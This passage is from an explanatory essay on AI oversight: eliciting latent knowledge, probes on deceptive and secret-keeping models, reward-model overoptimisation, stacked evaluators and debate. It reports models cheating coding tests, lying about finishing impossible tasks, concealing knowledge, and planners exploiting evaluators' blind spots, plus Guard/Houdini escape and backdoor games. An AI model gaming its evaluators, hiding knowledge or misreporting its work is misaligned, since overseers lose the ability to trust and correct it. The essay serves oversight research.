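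Developers could penalise computation time instead, since the simulator must reason from the video afresh while the translator reuses work the predictor has already done. This fails if the labelled cases need only easy reasoning, because imitating a person then takes little computation, and looking things up in an enormous network may take more. Very hard cases don't necessarily help, since some, such as an encrypted message, would defeat both reporters. Christiano and colleagues still thought this approach was more promising than the others they had examined up to that point, because they couldn't rule out a clever set of cases that would give the translator a large enough advantage.

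A related penalty favours reporters that can answer before the predictor has finished. The predictor computes that the diamond is gone before it computes what the camera will show afterwards, so an honest reporter should be able to answer first. The counterexample is a careful robber who rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe before it has computed whether the robber will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so therefore answers sooner than the honest one.

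Consistency checks compare answers across many cases. Suppose two thefts are almost identical, but the robber makes a visible slip in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that case looks like a human simulator. The check stops working once training produces a dishonest reporter whose answers pass every consistency test people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a reporter is always possible, because otherwise the tests alone would be enough to determine the truth. They call their argument far from watertight, and think some consistency check might make honesty the easiest strategy.

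All of these counterexamples come from a deliberately strict procedure, in which one researcher proposes a training method and another needs to describe only one possible world where it fails. They show that none of the penalties is guaranteed to work, not that any of them would usually fail. Christiano put the chance that a solution for the worst case exists at about 50%. The report expressed hope for significant progress by the end of 2022, and in December of that year Christiano still named the problem as his focus.

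### Probes on models that answer falsely

Experiments can show which way the tie breaks in real networks. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. With Bob in the prompt, a model would accept 45 as the answer to 21 + 14 and reject 35, because it had been trained to add one to the first digit. They made 96 such models from eight language models and 12 sets of questions.

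They then trained probes to read the networks' internal states. A probe is a very simple classifier. At a given layer, the network's state is a list of numbers h₁ to hₙ, and the probe learns a weight for each:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

A high score means the probe classifies the statement as true. For the main test, the researchers trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice prompts. They then tested the probes on the hardest quarter in Bob prompts, where the model's own answers were unreliable.

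The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. A probe that had learned Bob's answers got 0.53 on these questions, and one trained on correct labels for hard questions in Alice prompts got 0.87. The best easy-question probe got 0.79, which recovers about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When training and test questions were equally difficult, the best method recovered 89%.

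This is a small, real version of the tie between the reporters. In Alice prompts, the truth and the model's coming answer are the same, so a probe could learn to track either. Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but some in later layers tracked the model's coming answer and so repeated Bob's errors. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well as it can on ordinary cases. That rule can be applied without labels for the untruthful cases, but the researchers used such labels to judge whether it worked.

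Results also varied widely around the average. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on questions about whether a city lies in the Northern Hemisphere but only 40% on science exam questions. An AUROC of 0.79 means the probe ranks about a fifth of the pairs wrongly.

One of the methods resembles a consistency check. It uses almost no labels and searches for a probe that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to about one. These probes rarely copied the model's false answers. They recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, even though being able to use all of them is the main advantage of a method that needs so few labels.

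Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect false answers without working out the true ones. Their detector learned the usual pattern of probe scores across the layers on Alice's easy questions and flagged cases that departed from it. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. An honest assessment of an unprecedented plan might also look unusual, so it would be hard to decide how large a departure to flag.

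The results are good evidence that a network can represent the truth while it answers falsely. They are weaker evidence about the human simulator, because Bob's errors followed simple rules and no probe could have tracked everything a person would believe. The fine-tuning also taught the models the correct answers in Alice prompts, which may have made the truth easier to find inside the models.

### Secrets that researchers planted

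More recent experiments use models that hide something. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds. One gives hints about a secret word without ever using it. Another follows an encoded instruction that it will not reveal. The third acts on knowledge of the user's gender but denies having it. A smaller AI model, the auditor, used various techniques to try to guess each secret.

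The most effective technique needed no access to the network's internals. The auditor wrote the first words of the model's reply, such as an announcement that it was about to reveal its secret, and let the model finish the sentence. In a similar technique, the model wrote the user's next message. Both succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. They did worse on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English word, but asking for it in another language helped.

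Tools that read the network's internal state also helped the auditor, but less. They were largely ineffective when the auditor asked directly for the secret word, but worked much better while the model was giving hints. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, which may leave little trace of the secret to read. An official might therefore learn more from the network's state while it writes the pumping schedule than while it answers questions afterwards.

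How well the internal tools worked depended heavily on how the researchers planted the secret. In an earlier draft of the study, the secret-word models had trained on little besides conversations about the word. Their internal states always leaned towards it, which made the internal tools unrealistically effective. The final version mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. A few months earlier, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) had reported that both internal and external methods could recover the secret word from a first version of the model.

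*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows how widespread the problem is. It compared 33 specially trained models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to their originals. Differences in internal activity revealed what the training had been about, even when the models were processing unrelated text. The paper concludes that these traces are artificially strong, and that ordinary training on varied data would leave much weaker and more scattered ones. So when a tool finds a secret that was deliberately trained into a model, it may be detecting these artificially strong traces.

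### Censorship as a natural experiment

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used models that already concealed knowledge, so the researchers did not have to plant any. Several Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The researchers tested two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Both often answered questions on these subjects falsely but occasionally answered truthfully, which showed that they had the knowledge. The researchers collected 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts that a full set of answers would contain.

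Three techniques most reliably produced more truthful answers: removing the formatting that marks a text as a conversation, showing the model truthful answers to unrelated questions, and fine-tuning it to be honest about unrelated subjects. The best of these also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none eliminated false answers.

Detecting the falsehoods was easier. When the researchers asked a censored model whether its own response was false, it did almost as well as an uncensored model. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate and took less compute to run. This is the best evidence so far for Christiano's hope that an evaluator can draw on what the planner's network knows, because the same network produced the falsehood and then recognised it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) builds on a similar idea by training a second persona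 inside a model to reveal what the model knows. It cites earlier findings that models explain their own computations better than other models can.

These results call for caution. The developers had probably trained the models to avoid certain answers, not to misjudge those answers afterwards, whereas Christiano's evaluator is trained directly on its judgements, through human approval. The researchers also preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, so the knowledge they studied was not fully hidden.

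### Knowledge that a planner acquires by itself

In all of these experiments, people knew the answer they were trying to extract. Cywiński and colleagues even told the auditor what kind of secret to look for, and when the secret was a gender, the auditor had only two options. But an official reading the pumping schedule would have no reason to ask about when the gauge is read. A general question might still be enough. If an honest reporter answered that the gauge would not show the true state of the wells, the official could reject the schedule without learning how the trick worked.

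That depends on whether the network represents what it is being asked about. People have concepts for a secret word, a user's gender and a massacre. A planner that taught itself hydrology might sort the world in ways that match no human idea of a well or a leak, and Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches of this kind. A probe that detects truth in statements about capital cities and sums may have no equally clear pattern to detect in such a planner. Cywiński and colleagues expect secrets that arise during long and varied training to be more spread out in the network and harder to extract than the ones they planted.

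Some of a planner's skill may not be knowledge in this sense. A planner that learns from results could open a certain valve every March without representing what the valve does to the gauge. In the vault example, the predictor had to represent the theft to predict the video. If the planner's training never required it to predict salt levels, even a perfectly honest reporter might have no knowledge of the valve's effect to report.

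Mallen and colleagues point out that an imperfect probe can still be useful, even if it is no more accurate than the other checks, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans and a probe misses 20% of them. If the mistakes are independent, only 0.2% get past both. But if training has produced a probe that tracks what people would believe, it will miss the same plans the official wrongly approves, and the full 1% will get through. On ordinary plans, which people judge correctly, this probe would look the same as one that tracks the truth.

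## When the planner searches for plans the evaluator will approve

A planner may train on an evaluator's scores, or write many plans and submit the one that scores best. Either way, it favours plans that score well, including those the evaluator has overrated. An evaluator can therefore be accurate about typical plans and still be wrong about many of the plans that reach the official.

### Five hundred harmful candidates

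Suppose the city's evaluator wrongly approves 1% of harmful pumping plans. If it sees one harmful plan, the chance of a false approval is 0.01. If it sees n of them and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If an evaluator has an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving each harmful plan, the chance that it approves at least one of 500 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The chance passes one half at the 69th plan. To keep it to 1% over 500 plans, the evaluator could wrongly approve only about one harmful plan in 50,000. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 150,000 harmful test plans with no mistakes.

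Independence is a strong assumption. Five hundred versions of one trick, such as flushing the salt gauge at slightly different hours, will probably all pass or all fail, so the chance that at least one passes stays near 1%. If the 500 plans are versions of 20 different tricks, the chance is about 18%. But an evaluator that misses a trick once will probably keep missing it, and a planner in training gets a high score each time it repeats the trick.

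The calculation also assumes that every candidate is harmful. A planner that isn't looking for harmful plans might write one by accident 1% of the time. If the evaluator approves 90% of sound plans and 1% of harmful ones, and the city picks an approved plan at random, the chance that it is harmful is about one in 8,900. But cities don't pick at random. If the planner submits its highest-scoring plan, the outcome depends on whether the harmful plans the evaluator approves score higher than the sound ones. They easily could, because a plan looks better when its worst drawback is hidden.

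### Noise and blind spots

A high score can mislead in more than one way, and some ways are much worse than others. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, start with the mildest case, where the score is the true quality plus random noise. If both follow bell curves and are independent, the average true quality of plans with score s is

mean quality + (s − mean score) × quality variance / (quality variance + noise variance)

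With both means at zero and equal variances, a plan that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. An official who picks the top-scoring plan should expect it to be worth less than its score but more than any lower-scoring plan, so searching more never makes the expected result worse.

A planner that searches for high scores can exploit the evaluator's blind spots. For example, if longer answers were always better in the evaluator's training cases, it may have learned to reward length, even when extra words no longer help. The search then leads the planner to proposals where the rule no longer holds. In the water company's one-day schedules, strong and steady pressure may always have gone with good service. An evaluator that learned to reward pressure would then favour the ten-year plan that pumps the aquifer hardest.

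### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation is pushing an evaluator's score so high that true quality levels off or falls. Measuring it takes many judgements of true quality, so Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller evaluators with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then either selected the language model answers that a small evaluator scored highest, or trained the language model to get high scores from that evaluator, and recorded how the gold model's scores changed.

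They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the evaluator's favourite is kept. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases, they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(new probability of an answer / original probability)

The average is over the answers the new system gives, and KL is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of KL, the researchers found that these curves fit the gold score R:

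best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is measured in standard deviations of the gold score and is zero for the original model. The constant α describes how quickly quality improves early on, and β describes how quickly further searching erodes the gains. Both constants depend on the method and the evaluator. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

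The table applies the best-of-n formula to two imaginary evaluators with α = 1.

| Plans compared | KL | True gain, β = 0.2 | True gain, β = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 1.6 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 5.2 | 1.24 | 0.20 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

Both evaluators help choose among a dozen plans, though the gain from the first is about 50% larger. With 60,000 plans, the first still helps, but the second picks a plan worse than the planner's average.

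The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger evaluators had a lower β, so they withstood more searching. Evaluators with fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons were hardly better than chance. A planner five times larger did not overoptimise more. This is encouraging about a widening capability gap, but the main experiment compared only two planner sizes.

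Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating to stronger systems. Their models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and the curves may no longer hold once models can. The gold model also can't represent cases where people choose wrongly, as they did with the simulated robot hand.

Training a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model as the evaluator, doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that do this, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

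### How much searching the data can support

A newer study asks how far developers can search before they run out of information about what people want. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve:

average gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

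Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the largest KL divergence the search may use, M is the number of comparisons people have made, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to the question. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. Even a perfect judge can gain no more than it would by picking the best of those relevant answers, and the best of many draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

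If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit by only about 37%. Doubling the divergence that the data can support requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and three evaluators of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and selected the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score grew in line with the square root of log M. This fit was clearly better than plain log M for the two larger evaluators, but only slightly better for the smallest. They did not train a planner or use human judgements, so the experiment measured only the effect of selection.

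For an untrainable plan, the important quantity is p. If none of the plans that people have compared is a candidate for the case at hand, p is zero and so is the limit, which means that searching for approval gains nothing on average. This result assumes that the quality of one answer carries no information about any other. It therefore doesn't prove Alfour's objection, because Alfour and Christiano disagreed about whether evaluation skill carries over.

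### Passing the test without doing the task

Language models already try to pass tests without doing the work. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute, cites two figures from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that can't be completed honestly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible task in 29% of samples.

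Two secondary accounts of Anthropic's system cards, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* and a set of notes titled *Reward Hacking*, give rates for several models, with and without an instruction not to cheat.

| Model | No instruction | Told not to cheat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
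| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

The instruction clearly helps, and it seems to help Opus 4.7 the most. Every figure is a multiple of 2.5 points, so there may have been as few as 40 attempts per cell. If so, the gap between 45% and 37.5% is three attempts.

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* reports a rate of 7% for the previous model, GPT-5.4. Such rates depend heavily on what counts as deception. In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, a stricter definition cut GPT-5's rate on an impossible coding task from 57% to 2.1%.

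Cheating can also make it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it half the time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR's estimate for this OpenAI model was 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

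Misbehaviour is much rarer in everyday work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card says the model goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* cites the card's finding that, in about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI partly blames overeagerness to finish the task.

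The two kinds of figure measure different things. On an impossible task, a model can pass only by cheating, so a model that keeps trying to pass will find a way to cheat. A city might unknowingly give its planner such a task by asking for a plan that supplies five million people from one aquifer without harming it. If no such plan exists, the evaluator has misjudged every plan it scores highly.

These tests were mostly programs that check code, and nobody has shown that the models were studying an AI judge for weaknesses. Bowkis and colleagues argue that serious errors can occur without deliberate sabotage. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones they are least likely to catch. Some will also be mistakes no human colleague would make, so reviewers won't think to look for them.

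### Is judging easier than producing?

Hope for AI evaluators depends largely on the idea that recognising good work is easier than doing it. Leike relied on this idea in 2022 when he proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to speed up alignment research. People would check its proposals. In the online discussion that followed, he distinguished a strong version of the idea from a weaker one.

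The strong version of the claim is that people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. Rejecting some good proposals matters less, because the system can write more. Leike thought the strong version was probably false, though he wasn't sure it would be false for the first useful systems. The weaker version is that people who have AI help with both tasks are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He was generally optimistic about AI-assisted supervision of this kind.

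One critic replied with an example in which 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals look promising to a reviewer but only 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. A system that produces a random promising proposal would almost never produce a correct one, and selecting more strongly for proposals that look promising wouldn't help. Longer review reduces the number that look promising. The critic guessed that 2³⁰⁰ proposals might pass the quick reviews used in training, and 2¹⁵⁰ might pass five years of thought by a leading researcher. Even after those five years, wrong proposals would outnumber correct ones by about a million billion to one.

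A defender of Leike's view objected that persuasive wrong papers must vastly outnumber correct ones in human research too, and yet people make progress. The count doesn't show which proposals a real researcher or AI system is likely to write. The critics replied that a human author makes honest mistakes but rarely sets out to look right while being wrong, and can examine the reasoning behind a proposal as well as the text. Reviewers who accept good human work rely partly on the author's honesty.

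The participants also argued about cryptography. One said that a good cipher is clearly easier to recognise than to design, and that an attack, or a good argument that a security proof has missed something, is easier to recognise than to invent. A critic replied that designing a cipher such as AES may have taken a tenth of the effort that went into learning what makes a cipher secure, and that nobody can yet prove AES secure. The critic added that anyone who could reliably recognise a secure cipher would find it easy to make one.

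Approving a cipher, or a plan too dangerous to train on, means concluding that no successful attack is left to find. The official's job is therefore hardest when nobody has pointed to a flaw. An attack may be easy to recognise once somebody has found it, and a critic's job is easier when there is a specific flaw to point to.

The most useful suggestion in the discussion was that whether it is easier to fool the reviewer or to do good work depends on the length of the review. Fooling the reviewer is easier when the review is short, but good work soon becomes easier when the review is long and well-informed critics can point out flaws. The official can give the final version of a dangerous plan a long review, but training a planner takes scores for thousands of plans, and most of those reviews have to be short. By the time of the long review, the planner has already learned what gets past the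 short ones.

### Planners that aim for the grade

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 against building an agent whose goal is a high grade, however good the grader is. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares about how hard she thinks he is working. At first, both do their homework. But as the second child grows cleverer, he discovers what else affects her opinion. She has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously prefers plans that keep her son near him, so the boy spends more time around the teacher and less on his work. If he became vastly more intelligent than his mother, he could find an argument so persuasive that she gave him top marks for anything, whereas the first child would have no reason to look for one.

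In Turner's story, the second child has exactly the goal the mother trained for, so the training did not fail. He argues that simpler goals would not help, because a sufficiently capable agent that wants a high grade for petting dogs will also search for ways to fool the grader. He does not expect making the grader smarter along with the agent to help either. Evaluating a plan may normally be easier than writing one, but that advantage can disappear when the writer knows how the evaluator works and designs the plan to defeat it.

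He objects to agents that pursue grades, but accepts that developers might use grades in training to produce an agent that cares about what the grades are meant to measure. Christiano also hoped that training would select a planner that tries to produce good actions. But a planner that cares about the aquifer and one that cares about its score do equally well in training whenever the scores are right, and the second can do better where the evaluator makes mistakes. This is the same problem as with the human simulator and the direct translator, except that it concerns the planner's goals.

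A planner with the right goal would not search for the evaluator's mistakes, but developers could still select for those mistakes unintentionally each time they kept the plan, or the version of the planner, that scored best. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, best-of-n sampling gave the language model no new goals, yet quality peaked and then fell as selection increased, because the selection happened outside the model.

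### Retraining, second opinions and shorter searches

Developers can retrain the evaluator on the planner's latest proposals. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit for reinforcement learning. If developers retrain the evaluator at k equal stages and the constants stay the same, the final gold score becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The added term is βd log k, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from four to eight. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes diminishing gains from retraining. The formula is an extrapolation that Gao and colleagues did not test, and it assumes that somebody labels the new proposals correctly at every stage. The company can label ordinary pumping schedules by running them, but the labels for an untrainable plan come from the people who may have been fooled. If they were, retraining teaches the new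 evaluator to repeat their mistake.

Several evaluators are harder to fool than one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) supports this for reward models, and later work cited by Aouad and colleagues found that such groups reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Suppose the city requires approval from three evaluators, each of which wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans. If their mistakes are independent, only one harmful plan in a million passes all three, and the chance that at least one of 500 harmful plans passes is 0.05%. If all three share one in ten of their false approvals, that chance rises to about 39%, and training a planner against all three would push it towards the plans they all wrongly approve.

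Developers can also reduce the risk by comparing fewer plans. Suppose a fraction h of the plans that a planner writes are harmful before any selection. However bad the evaluator is, the best-scoring of n such plans is harmful with probability at most n × h, because a harmful plan can only be chosen if it is among the n. If h is one in 100,000 and the city compares 500 plans, the risk is at most 0.5%. With 60,000 plans, the limit rises to 60%, which is too high to be useful.

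This protection depends on which outputs the evaluator overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two faulty evaluators in a small mathematical model where the average true reward is 0.31 before any selection. The first evaluator overrates outputs that are initially rare. Unlimited selection using its scores lowers the true reward to about 0.10, while a tightly bounded search raises it to 0.60. The second overrates a bad output that is initially common, and even the bounded search then lowers the true reward to 0.04, while the evaluator's own score is 0.87.

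Developers also have to decide when to stop optimizing. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but Gao and colleagues found that it acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score reachable at a given distance from that model. The best stopping point is the peak of the gold curve, and developers need true labels to find it. They could find the peak on ordinary plans and stop at the same point on dangerous ones, if the evaluator is no easier to fool about dangerous plans. They would also need to know h. A company can estimate h for ordinary plans from the results of the plans it carried out, but for plans too dangerous to carry out, the estimate is another judgement that hasn't been checked against results.

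## Whether errors grow when evaluators are stacked

Recursive evaluation is meant to help people judge plans they can't check unaided, by building up one evaluator at a time. But each evaluator learns from judgements that people made with the previous one's help, so a mistake near the bottom of the stack can pass into every evaluator above it.

### Ten generations

Suppose a stack has ten generations, and people judge each one soundly with probability 0.98. If the ten judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are sound is

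0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

For a 99% chance over ten generations, each judgement could go wrong only about once in a thousand times.

The assumption that each judgement stays sound 98% of the time matters much more than whether failures are independent. At that rate, the chance that all ten judgements are sound is 80% if failures never coincide and 98% if they always do.

This estimate could be too pessimistic. If people find and correct half of the unsound judgements before training on them, the overall chance rises to about 90%. Some mistakes also don't matter to the plan being judged. For example, an evaluator's poor grasp of pipe prices is harmless when the danger is salt.

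The estimate could also be far too optimistic, because developers would measure how often an evaluator is sound on early generations, whose work people can still check. If that rate fell by two percentage points a generation, from 98% for the first to 80% for the tenth, the chance that all ten are sound would be only about 31%. Mistakes also become harder to fix in later generations, because people look for them with the help of evaluators that may have inherited them.

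### Guards and Houdinis

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated the chance of success at each step from games between language models. One player, the Guard, does the overseeing, and the other, the Houdini, tries to get past it. The researchers gave each model a rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess:

P(the Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

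G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's. Players with equal ratings each have an even chance of winning, and a player who leads by 400 points has a 10 in 11 chance.

The researchers measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then fitted lines showing how skill in each role rises with general ability. A line can be flat at the bottom, where models are too weak to play, and at the top, where they can't play any better. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, whatever their general ability.

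To model nested oversight, the researchers start with a trusted Guard and split the gap in general ability between it and the final Houdini into n equal steps. After each success, a model as able as the Houdini just overseen becomes the next Guard. Oversight succeeds only if the Guard wins every time, so the overall chance is the product of the n separate chances. The researchers pick the n that makes this product largest. With a total gap of 400 points, they get these rates:

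| Game | What the Guard must do | Chance that nested oversight succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Work out, with the other villagers, which player is the hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models have argued for opposite ones | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberately hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story about an AI company | 9.4% |

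A debate judge who guesses is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing. The rates fall further when the final Houdini is stronger.

Whether extra steps help depends on who has the edge when both players are equally able. In the simplest case, where skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, the overall chance is

P = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400))]ⁿ

where D is the total gap and a is the Guard's lead over a Houdini of the same general ability. For a gap of 400 points, the formula gives:

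| Guard's lead (a) | One step | Two steps | Ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9% | 6% | 0.03% |
| 400 | 50% | 58% | 31% |
| 800 | 91% | 94% | 88% |

Stacking evaluators works only if judging a plan is already easier than producing a convincing bad one. If the two are equally easy, every extra step lowers the chance of success. Even when the Guard has a large advantage, two steps work better than ten here, because ten contests give it more chances to lose.

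The results on this varied by game. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability helped Guards more than Houdinis. In Backdoor Code it helped Houdinis more, though mainly because more capable models wrote more working backdoors, not because their backdoors were harder to spot. Even the strongest Houdinis didn't clearly win more than half their Backdoor Code games against the weakest Guards, so the 10.0% figure seems to come from extending the fitted lines beyond the matches actually played.

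These percentages are weak evidence about any real stack. Engels and colleagues told models to misbehave instead of training them to, tested only single steps, and assumed the steps were independent. A planner that makes honest mistakes might be easier to oversee than these models, while one trained against its evaluator might be harder.

### Critiques of critiques

An official who can't judge a plan might still be able to judge two critics' arguments about it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judging gets easier with each layer of criticism. (This is a different team from the one behind the automated weak-to-strong researchers.) In their method, a first-level critic reads two answers to a question, then gives an answer with reasons. A second-level critic reads the two answers and two such critiques. A third-level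 critic reads all of that and two second-level critiques.

In the first experiments, which used only people, 32 graduates worked on sets of 64 multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for first answers to 83%, 91% and 94% over the three levels of critique. In English reading, it rose from 49% to 58%, 61% and 67%. The critics also became more confident and took no longer than people who answered the questions directly.

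Each level draws on all the work below it, so a third-level critique takes about as much effort as seven separate answers. Third-level critiques were more accurate than a majority vote among seven answers, which was right 86% of the time in mathematics and 57% in English. But a majority vote among three second-level critiques was right 91% and 63% of the time, and the third level beat that vote by only about two or three questions out of 64.

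People then judged the work of two Qwen models on harder questions. Working alone, they answered 34% of the English questions correctly. When they could see the larger model's work, they scored 67% at the first level, 64% at the second and 72% at the third. In mathematics they scored 44% alone, then 69%, 70% and 66%. Seeing the model's work raised their scores a lot, but adding levels did not steadily improve them.

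A person judging a model's answers could match its accuracy by accepting all of them, so the fairer comparison is with the model. In ten of twelve comparisons, people were more accurate than the model outputs they were judging, by 1.6 to 8.6 percentage points. This kind of oversight can therefore improve accuracy, at least on exam questions.

When models did all the work, critiques at every level mostly struggled to improve on first answers. Wen and colleagues looked more closely at two models on questions they usually got wrong. Given one right answer and one wrong one, Qwen2.5 14B was correct about 55% of the time at the first level and 52% at the third. Given two wrong answers, it found the right answer less than 2% of the time at every level. Gemma 2 9B did so 14% of the time at the first level but less than 3% at the third.

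An extra layer can thus settle some disagreements, but it usually doesn't correct a mistake that both sides make. If two assistants overlook seawater, the critic above them probably will too. These were small models from 2024, and current ones may be better at finding an answer that neither side proposed.

### Mistakes that models have in common

How often both sides are wrong together depends on how alike they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

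k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The first term, c_obs, is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. The second, c_exp, is the share expected if their mistakes were independent.

Suppose two evaluators each give the right verdict, safe or harmful, on 90% of plans. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 1% of plans, and c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If k is 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5% of plans, so an official who investigates only when the evaluators disagree would miss more than five times as many mistakes as if their mistakes were independent.

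Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is. Nine AI judges marked the answers of 39 models to thousands of hard exam questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and that a large Llama model was right 67% of the time. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored lower than the Llama model, 41% to 51%.

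The researchers also found that leading models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If that trend continues, a stack of the best available evaluators will provide fewer independent opinions than it has evaluators.

This is a drawback of Christiano's shared network, because the evaluator's head has the same gaps as the planner. A second evaluator from a different developer might detect what the first one misses, but it would have no access to the planner's latent knowledge.

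### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

Debate rewards one system for finding fault with another, which may expose mistakes that a neutral critic would miss. Suppose a planner claims that the coastal wells will stay fresh for ten years. Its opponent disputes the estimate of how quickly rain refills the aquifer. The planner defends the estimate with rainfall records, and the opponent replies that the rain gauge stood in a wetter valley until 1998. The official can settle the debate by looking up where the gauge stood, without understanding the rest of the plan.

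*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of this method called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into, say, 200 smaller claims that together imply it. At least one of them must be false, but neither debater can tell which. The opponent has to choose one to challenge and will usually choose a true one, so the false claim survives. Earlier researchers saw such arguments arise without setting out to produce them.

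One earlier solution requires a debater to write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. For a large computer program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece works. This solution avoids the problem but loses debate's main advantage, that people have to examine only a small part of the argument.

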